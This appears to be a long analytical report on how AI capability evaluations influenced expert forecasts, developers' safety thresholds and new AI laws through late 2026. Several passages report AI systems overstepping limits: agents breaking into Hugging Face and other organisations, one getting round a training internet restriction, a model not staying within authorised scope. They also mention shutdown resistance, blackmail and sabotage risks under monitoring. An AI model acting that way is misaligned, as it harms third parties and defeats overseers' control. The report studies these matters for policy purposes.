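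None of this overturns the trend. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth, which METR found using a formula that did not assume it. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates time horizons on a separate benchmark and finds that they double about every five months. The horizons themselves differ, however, with Claude Opus 4.6 at nearly 38 hours on that benchmark and about 12 on METR's suite. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also took the clear trend as a sign that METR was measuring something real. But it noted that all of METR's tasks were scored automatically, and that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) works best on such tasks.

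The complaint is therefore much stronger against forecasts built on the chart than against the chart itself. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January update, said the faster growth suggested a median of three years until artificial general intelligence, but also expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. The chart alone supports neither prediction. A forecaster also has to decide how long a horizon amounts to general intelligence and how long the recent growth rate will last, and those decisions are guesses however precise METR's figures are.

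### One result, several theories

A deeper objection is that a test result has no meaning without a theory of how it extends to other situations. Suppose one model is only a table of the correct answers to a test. It gets full marks but can do nothing else. Suppose another model can do everything but deliberately answers every question wrong. Neither model is realistic, but from the results alone, no one could distinguish the first from a capable model or the second from an incapable one. People who start with different theories may therefore interpret the same score differently, and more scores of the same kind may not resolve their disagreement.

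Naam similarly disputes METR's chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing it with records of how AI agents perform on real research inside companies. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and, after he adjusted for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The corresponding estimates derived from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. He concludes that the charts misrepresent both what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

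OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which draws on the company's own records, gives a more hopeful picture of the agents. It reports that between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the estimated task lengths are right, this suggests that the 50% horizon on real work was around two hours in October. METR had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for another company's model in the spring, so the gap at 50% is at least about eightfold, which is large but far smaller than Naam's.

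Much of an eightfold gap could come from the difference between contractors and people who know the work, which METR had put at 5 to 18 times. The larger gap at 80% needs another explanation. On real work, agents apparently fail at a fair number of short tasks and succeed at a fair number of long ones, so length is a poorer guide to difficulty than it is in METR's suite. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. Forecasters using the same company's records will care more about the 80% figure if they think AI must be reliable before it transforms research, and more about the 50% figure if they think people can check the work and discard the failures.

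Evidence can still help, despite this objection. People who disagree about what a result means can often say which further result would bear on the disagreement, and researchers can then look for it. Critics said that METR's tasks were too tidy, and METR added tasks that require judgement. Naam credits METR with understanding this gap and working to close it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual work from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that led Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. These results limit what anyone can reasonably claim from benchmarks.

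Evaluations have not brought the two sides together. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian still described researchers' opinions on the speed of AI progress as wildly divergent, and contrasted *AI 2027* with *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. When METR published its November update, Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and said he was not surprised that models fell short on them. Kokotajlo's group, meanwhile, had shortened its timelines again. Each side could find support in METR's work that month.

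By Open Philanthropy's standard, the timelines route has mostly failed to narrow the disagreement about where AI is heading. It has done more to change what people disagree about. In 2023 people could dispute whether language models would ever carry out long tasks on their own. By late 2026 that was hard to dispute for software tasks with a clear test of success, and people were arguing instead about how far such success carries over to messy work and whether AI is already speeding up its own development. The time horizon gave both sides a common number to argue about, and it was a fairly good measure until the spring of 2026.

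## Did test results trigger safeguards?

Disagreement among experts matters less when evaluations are meant to trigger safeguards, because that depends on how developers respond to their tests. Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced several times that a model had reached a threshold in the company's own policy, or that they could not rule this out. They usually added protections before release and seldom held anything back for long.

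### Biological weapons, 2025

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had not established that the model could give serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But its policy required the protections whenever the company could not show that a model was far enough below the capability threshold, so an uncertain test result was enough to trigger them.

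Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be below the threshold for AI Safety Level 3 safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company started work on the safeguards anyway because it expected one of its next models to need them. The main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers as they appear and block those that would help with a weapon. Anthropic aimed these at "universal jailbreaks", methods that repeatedly get round a model's safeguards, and did not try to stop someone extracting a single, commonly available fact.

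The company put in place more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights, and a cap limited how fast data could leave the company's systems. Model weights are so large that stealing them under a low enough cap would take a long time, which gives the company a chance to notice.

This is close to what Karnofsky had described, but Anthropic had adjusted some of the terms, according to its public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic 2026). Eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the security standard, which no longer covered sophisticated insiders. In October 2024, it had acknowledged that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin it had promised, and that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence.

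The post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that Anthropic had not published its promised definition of ASL-4 when Opus 4 came out. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code. It treated the system as "High" in biology under its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to a scaling policy. A model counts as High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Like Anthropic, OpenAI judged its own model. It had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could give such help and called the decision precautionary. It trained the model to refuse more requests that have both peaceful and harmful uses, and added monitors that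 checked its output.

### Hacking, 2026

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI again called this a precaution, because it had not shown that the model could carry out a whole attack by itself. It added monitoring and limited some of the more advanced uses to people it had vetted.

Anthropic had much stronger evidence in April, when the hacking tests of Claude Mythos Preview led it to limit access to vetted partners. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), in November it was still offering the newest version, Mythos 5.2, only through verification programmes for cybersecurity and biomedical research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has cited delaying Mythos as one of the company's costly safety decisions, and Mowshowitz accepted in *Anthropic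 Versus Anthropic* that it was costly.

A test result led to this restriction, but no threshold in Anthropic's policy required it. The company decided what to do after seeing the result. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy had never had a formal threshold for cyber operations. It had only listed them as a capability under assessment, and Anthropic removed that listing in February 2026, two months before it announced Mythos Preview.

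OpenAI did have a threshold in place for GPT-6 Astra. Its framework has a "Critical" level above High. A model would reach Critical if, for instance, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The 2025 version of the framework requires safeguards before release for a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was at the Critical level. It stopped any internal work on Astra if the work did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity, less than seven months after its first High model. The release began two days later with a public version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers got access to Astra's full abilities.

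Astra is the closest match so far to the sequence Karnofsky set out, since OpenAI stopped some work while its controls were not good enough. But it is hard to know how much the tests contributed to that decision. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, so by August the company had evidence from a real break-in and a strong reason to look careful. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested a version of Astra before release, but it reported its results on 28 September, when the release was well under way.

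### What the policy changed inside Anthropic

A developer might have added all these safeguards without any policy. The best evidence on this comes from Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its policy. In February 2026 he judged the old version against three goals he held in 2023. He had wanted such policies to push developers to work urgently on mitigations, try out practices that regulators could later require, and bring people closer to agreement about the risks. He wrote that a long voluntary pause had never been a core goal.

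Karnofsky counted the defences against jailbreaks as a partial success. A classifier is of little use unless it runs inside Anthropic's products, costs little to run, and stays in place when customers complain that it blocks harmless requests. Partners who sell the model on their own platforms have to run it too. All this required help from teams with other priorities and different ideas of what was dangerous. Because Anthropic had publicly declared the goal, someone had the authority to press those teams for help. Karnofsky believes the company would not have reached the same level of protection without something like the policy, though he is unsure whether it was worth the effort. He was not a neutral source, but his praise is more believable because he was explaining why he wanted to replace the policy.

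He thought the results on security were mixed. Anthropic hired more security staff and worked harder on protecting the weights. But it concentrated on a few prominent measures, especially the cap on outgoing data, and he worried that it had neglected the dull work that protects a company against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it should stop a technically skilled employee with authorised access to the weights, a goal he considered unrealistic in the time available.

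The higher levels caused the most trouble. People at Anthropic generally understood them to require protection against state-backed attackers, and its leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something equivalent. A finding that a model had reached a threshold could therefore badly damage the company and, he thought, do the public little good. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the abilities or that the safeguards were on track, but he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgements as a result.

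This is a problem for the if-then plan itself, because it means the test and the response are not independent. A harsher penalty for crossing a threshold does more good if the test finds that a model has crossed it, but it also gives a company that grades its own test more reason to find that the model has not. An outside evaluator would not feel that pressure in the same way. Karnofsky and Anthropic instead chose to make the penalty milder.

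He was more satisfied, within limits, with progress on regulation and consensus. Several laws now require developers to have policies of this kind, though none he knew of came close to requiring ambitious mitigations or a pause. He also thought the policies had led to more public analysis of risk. When Anthropic considered weakening a safeguard, staff would point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update of a public report. Anthropic was less positive about consensus. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company acknowledged that its policy had not produced agreement on how risky particular models were.

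### The grey zone

Anthropic adopted ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months later, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

A cautious developer acts when it cannot rule out a danger, but a legislator or rival company asked to accept a costly restriction will usually want proof that the danger exists. Karnofsky now thinks METR's 2023 escape clause, under which a developer would declare its own scaling unsafe, was based on an overestimate of how much tests would reveal. A company whose tests neither rule out nor prove a danger cannot honestly make that declaration, and if it pauses anyway, he expects others to dismiss the pause as a false alarm and carry on.

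A laboratory trial shows how hard it is to resolve ambiguous test results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with both the internet and language models. The participants attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from genetic material. Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

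The difference is far too small to mean anything, but the trial does not show that the models were useless. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. With so few successes, a standard trial would need about 640 participants, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from a 6.6% success rate. The trial ran in the summer of 2025, and better models were already available when its results appeared. A larger trial would face the same delay.

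Test results are more conclusive in some fields than in others. Evaluators can have a model attack a copy of a real browser, and if it succeeds, few people will deny that it can hack. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment with a pathogen. This may be why Anthropic had much clearer grounds for restricting Mythos Preview than for adding safeguards to Opus 4. The most dangerous outcomes people fear from AI, such as a loss of control, also seem hard to test directly.

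Critics who wanted developers to bear the burden of proof could answer that a precautionary rule should apply in the grey zone. Karnofsky would accept something like that for the whole industry, backed by regulation, but he thinks it is a mistake for one company to bind itself to the rule while others do not.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic put this view into version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund report that version 3.0 dropped this language. It also moved the most demanding safeguards, including security against theft by state-level attackers, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it will promote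 them but does not promise to follow them if other companies do not.

Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections. It also promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals against which it grades its own progress, and a Risk Report every three to six months. In each Risk Report, Anthropic has to cover its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and explain why it thinks it is right to go ahead. If the decision to proceed rests partly on the argument that the company adds little to the risk others already create, the board must approve the report, and so must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint directors.

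Anthropic's Risk Reports use an argument in place of the old policy's tripwire. The August *Risk Report* (2026) defends a chain of claims about the danger that a misaligned model might sabotage the company's work. It argues, for example, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that monitoring would probably limit the harm if they did misbehave. It also lists weaknesses, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Readers can challenge any claim in the chain, which is an advantage over a bare statement that a model is below the line, but no particular response is required if they find a weak one.

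The roadmap has produced some results. Anthropic aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it finished in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run since April. Although Anthropic made that comparison itself, it met a specific safety goal early without the threat of a pause, as Karnofsky had hoped.

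The changes to thresholds are harder to defend. Under the old policy, a model would cross the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic would then have to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. On 10 February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but said that ruling out a crossing was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for such models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

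In May, Anthropic revised another threshold, for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In March 2025, a model would have crossed the corresponding threshold if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. By July 2026, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it would have to provide a team that has millions of dollars with a substitute for expertise that only a few hundred specialists in the world possess. It is hard to say which threshold is stricter, because the newer one concerns a smaller attacker but requires greater capability. In June, Anthropic concluded in its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give well-resourced attackers significant help but did not cross the threshold. That conclusion would have been harder to reach under the 2025 wording.

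There may be good reasons for each revision. Anthropic said the May change matched the danger it had in mind more closely, and precise thresholds written years ahead are bound to be wrong in places. But a threshold is supposed to commit a company to a decision before it knows how burdensome that decision will be, and it loses that value when the company changes it as its models get close.

### Had Anthropic promised to stop?

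The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, allowed an exception to its promised pause only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if "a clearly bad actor is scaling in so reckless a manner" that a global catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary competition from OpenAI or Google would not have qualified. The much looser second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

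The 2023 policy promised a unilateral pause, with a narrow exception and a general right to revise the document. From October 2024, the promise depended on what rivals did. Karnofsky's description of the policy as never meant to bind one company alone fits the October 2024 version better than the 2023 version.

Anthropic's staff also spoke as if the promise were firm. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, scolding a critic for missing the conditions under which the company had committed to pause. Habryka recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded that many statements from 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound firmer than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgement. Karnofsky also held Anthropic responsible for the impression.

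Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI but gave their own views, disliked version 3.0 at first but later came round to it. They thought Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise, pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that the risk it added was small even when it was not. Or it could openly drop the promise and offer something else, which they thought was the best choice. Losing the commitment to pause troubled them less than it troubled others because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever carry it out.

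They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought heavy public scrutiny, and they doubted that a Risk Report admitting to high risk would bring as much. They also worried that other companies, eleven of which had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's since 2023, would copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

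Mowshowitz agreed that it was better for Anthropic to admit it would not keep its promises than to break them quietly later. But he argued that they were promises, that people had relied on them when deciding whether to work for or support the company, and that Anthropic should lose trust as a result. He saw the new goals as statements of intent, but promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period in a way that really hurt the company. Painter, of METR, was concerned that without the tripwires, danger might rise gradually, with no single moment that raised an alarm.

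### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic reached the new threshold for AI research nine months after it rewrote the policy. By July, it had worded the threshold to apply if aggregate AI capabilities were improving, or were likely to improve, at double the usual rate, plausibly because AI was automating the research.

Early in November, in papers for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold. It also acknowledged that it had not always noticed immediately when its development sped up (UA.News, *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, citing TechCrunch). On 10 November, five days after METR reported that the pace of Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled, the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". *Derived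 from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) contrasted this with the Mythos 5.2 system card, dated a day earlier, in which Anthropic wrote that the model itself did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the one to investors was based on expected future models. A warning based on expected progress is also more useful than one issued when the danger is already present, as long as somebody acts on it.

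Anthropic had committed to a modest response. It had planned to complete ambitious research projects on security, log and analyse all activity in its AI development, examine its models' alignment systematically, and have an outside party review its Risk Reports. It had also planned to improve its search for jailbreaks, a goal it had already met in October. The industry-wide recommendation for the same threshold is much stricter. Under it, a developer should make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe.

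Although the policy did not require it, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pre-training, the first and largest stage of building its next model, from November until January. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 further employees to safety and security projects, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's explanation that the company had raised the standards it wanted to meet before training, and that no incident had prompted the decision. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) adds that the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the decision as a pause in general releases, though a delay to training goes further than that.

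The delay came less than three weeks after Anthropic declared the threshold met, but accounts of Amodei's essay describe a voluntary decision to meet a higher standard and do not mention the threshold as the reason. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded from the company's papers, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that it would not slow down on its own. Anthropic then did slow down, at least a little, and Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The delay is probably not the extended and costly pause that would prove Mowshowitz wrong.

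### Pauses that no threshold triggered

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI stopped work mostly in response to incidents, and it stopped more than it ever had in response to a threshold. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In September an agent got round a restriction on internet access during training. OpenAI then announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Anthropic, whose models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured tests, stopped its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

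These pauses show that developers can stop, which some critics had doubted, but they are poor evidence for the bet on evaluations. Although several of the incidents happened during evaluations, the developers were responding to what their agents had done to other people's computers, not to a test score that had crossed a threshold. The if-then plan was also meant to let developers act before an incident.

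In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The tests stopped the release before any customer had the model, but they were tests of behaviour, and the reports mention no threshold set in advance. OpenAI had just had two embarrassing incidents in which agents exceeded their limits, and it might have released the same model a year earlier. The decision suggests that capability tests, which funders began with, may no longer be the ones that matter most to developers.

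### How many cases fit the plan?

Seven cases through November 2026 are relevant to the original if-then model. A case fits the model if the developer named the threshold before getting the test result and put the safeguard in place before exposing others to the risk.

| Date | Model | Developer's conclusion | Response | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out the weapons threshold | Classifiers and stronger security | Yes |
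| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High in biology, as a precaution | Refusal training and monitoring | Yes |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High in cyber, as a precaution | Monitoring and vetted access | Yes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Below the AI research threshold, but hard to rule out | Report on sabotage; new, higher threshold two weeks later | No |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Serious hacking ability | Access for vetted partners only | Partly, as no threshold applied |
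| August–September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cyber | Halt to some internal work; limits on hacking abilities | Yes, though a real break-in came first |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's future models | Expected to meet the new AI research threshold | Security and monitoring projects; a delay to training that Anthropic did not tie to the threshold | Partly |

Four of the seven cases fit the plan, more than the most dismissive critics would predict. In three of the four, the developer acted because it could not rule the danger out, so the plan has worked more often as a precaution than in response to proof of danger. The protections were real, and Karnofsky says at least one set of them would have been weaker without the policy. In every case, though, the developer itself decided whether its model had reached the threshold.

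In all four cases that fit, the company could also build the safeguards quickly and still sell the model. In Karnofsky's example, a developer whose safeguards are not ready waits for as long as it takes. Astra's brief internal halt is the only case where a threshold clearly led to anything like such a wait. Anthropic expected to need security against state-backed thieves within about two years and did not know how to provide it. That would have been the first serious test of whether a developer would wait, but Anthropic changed the commitment before the test came.

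## Did evaluations persuade policymakers?

A company can rewrite its own safety policy as its models approach a threshold, which it cannot do with a law. By late 2026 Britain and the United States had institutes that test models, and the European Union and three American states had adopted rules that resemble frontier safety policies. It is much harder to show that a test result led any official to act.

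### Government testing institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute is the clearest example of the evaluation strategy's influence on government. It describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe the most advanced AI systems are. Within little more than a year of its launch in November 2023, it had published results on four language models from major companies and tested several models before their release. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the Prime Minister on AI, according to *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI.

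The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute at about the same time. Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, whose organisation had started METR. The two institutes signed a memorandum of understanding and began testing models jointly. In 2025 both dropped "safety" from their names, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

After ChatGPT, governments would probably have wanted their own AI experts anyway. But they could have asked those experts to study jobs or copyright. They built teams to test whether models can help with weapons and hacking, probably in part because other people had already begun such tests. The institutes may not have changed what companies do, however. The ControlAI adviser knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked, postponed or constrained before deployment.

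In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds above which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below the threshold. At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU recognised that governments have a role in setting thresholds. The AI Security Institute then started to identify capabilities that should trigger safeguards. It hoped to attach a set of tests to each threshold and decide in advance which results would count as crossing it. This was the if-then plan with a government running the tests, but the institute called it a longer-term ambition, and the companies' promises were voluntary and let them choose their own thresholds.

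### What the new rules require

The three state laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of their duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A model's test scores do not affect whether its developer is covered.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework describing how it "approaches" ten matters (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These include defining thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying mitigations based on assessment results, and using third parties to assess risk. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk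 from models it uses internally.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. Evaluators had been building tests for much the same dangers since 2022.

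New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. The replacement text in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten matters. It also gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must have a framework from 2028 and hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI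 Safety Law* (2026), neither California nor New York requires such audits.

The EU's AI Act places binding obligations on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers a voluntary way to meet them. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a company that signs must decide how much risk is acceptable before it deploys a model, and apply proportionate mitigations where possible. The drafters discussed dropping the requirement for independent external evaluation but kept it.

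| Rules | Must the developer test? | Must it use outside evaluators? | What must it publish? | Must it act when a model crosses a threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 (voluntary) | Yes | Yes, with two exemptions | Summaries where needed; full reports go to the EU's AI Office | Yes, under limits on risk that the company sets itself |
| California SB 53, 2025 | It must assess its own thresholds, by methods it chooses | No, but it must disclose how far it used them | Its framework and summaries of its assessments | Only as its own framework provides |
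| New York RAISE Act, 2026 text | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | As in California | Yes, but to audit compliance with the law, not to test models | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | As in California |

The exemptions in the EU Code could excuse many models from outside testing. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a company need not use outside evaluators if it cannot find a qualified one, or if its model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies. Companies establish that similarity partly by comparing benchmark scores, so a benchmark result can have legal weight, though the effect is to reduce testing.

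### Habryka and Karnofsky on the same laws

Habryka claimed in early 2026 that nobody had worked out how to connect capability evaluations to policy. He had seen no proposal for a conditional law that he considered even roughly workable, and he thought legislators were more interested in acting directly, for instance by making developers liable for harm or halting the construction of data centres. Karnofsky replied that SB 53 and the EU Code contain significant elements of the approach he had supported, whereas laws explicitly intended to slow AI down had made no progress.

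The state laws require a developer to comply with its own framework. For example, if the framework promises strong filters on any model that crosses its biology threshold, the developer breaks the law by selling such a model without them. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the higher figure is less than 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties.

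But the developer could raise the threshold before releasing the model without breaking any promise. It would then have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic replaced its threshold for AI research with a much higher one in February 2026, and such a rule would not have prevented that. The laws do make such changes harder to hide, and they forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

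Habryka is therefore right about the strict version of the plan. None of the three states requires a developer to delay if a model gets a particular test result. The EU Code comes closer because it requires companies to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, but the companies still choose that level themselves. Habryka counts the EU's AI Act as direct regulation anyway, since companies must meet its requirements whether or not a model has crossed a capability threshold.

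Karnofsky is right about the looser version, in which developers assess danger, apply mitigations and publicly explain both. A company that is large enough and does business in these places now needs a frontier safety policy, even if it never volunteered one. This requirement goes beyond testing, but a company can comply with a framework that sets low standards.

Legislators also removed some of SB 53's stronger provisions. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) amended the bill to make developers disclose when a model exceeded a threshold and document any mitigations they applied in response. That version also required outside audits from 2030. The final law has no audits and requires summaries of the assessments and their results. Habryka cites SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, as a near success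 for direct regulation. It would have created liability for harm, but the California Legislature's text also required annual outside audits from 2026, so the bill drew on both approaches.

### Did a test result change anyone's mind?

California's legislature gave its reasons in the opening section of SB 53. It found that the major developers had already made frontier safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. New York's text repeats this finding almost word for word. This is good evidence for Karnofsky's hope that company policies would serve as prototypes, because legislators took an existing practice and required the rest of the industry to adopt it.

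In the same section of SB 53, California legislators come closest to acknowledging that evidence about capabilities influenced them. They wrote that a report commissioned by the governor and testimony at legislative hearings "reflect the advances in AI model capabilities" that could pose catastrophic risk. They had evidently heard that models were becoming more dangerous and thought this was a reason to act. But they did not name a test or an evaluator, so the passage doesn't show whether they had in mind METR's results, a company's own announcements or the experts' general opinion.

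Evaluators had access to officials. Apollo Research's *Our Current Policy Positions* (2024) reports that over six months its staff met senior decision-makers at the EU's AI Office, the British institute, a UN advisory body, a Singaporean regulator and several American institutions. The first message it lists is that evaluations alone cannot assure safety. Some of the ideas also reached policymaking through people who had worked on them. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2023 paper that proposed a general scheme of testing for extreme risks, was one of the chairs who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter. The meetings and Bengio's role make influence likely, but neither shows that a particular finding changed a decision.

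Other influences on the laws are easier to document. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom emphasised the "absence of a comprehensive federal framework". The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Capitol News Illinois reported that amendments to the Illinois bill addressed concerns from Secure AI, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency.

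The ControlAI adviser's essay describes what works on politicians, based on the group's campaign for a ban on superintelligence. The adviser found the 2023 statement in which leading experts warned of extinction more useful than any technical result taken out of context. When ControlAI does cite tests, it now tends to choose Palisade Research's work on models that resist being shut down, or Anthropic's finding that models sometimes resort to blackmail. These behavioural tests need less explanation than a score on a hacking benchmark, because anyone can see what is wrong with blackmail. An organisation that wants a ban will naturally prefer frightening examples, so its experience may not apply to a regulator deciding which safeguards to require.

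OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, after Pritzker had signed the Illinois law, so the break-in cannot explain the law's passage. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the bill stalled in April 2025 and began moving again on 7 May 2026, the month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities. The Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. The timing fits the theory that a striking test result persuaded legislators, but it fits equally well with an ordinary end-of-session rush by legislators who could copy most of the text from California.

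In Washington, the incidents of 2026 seem to have had a more visible effect than any test. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. A bill for outside checks on developers originated earlier. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in late July, based on a draft they had already released.

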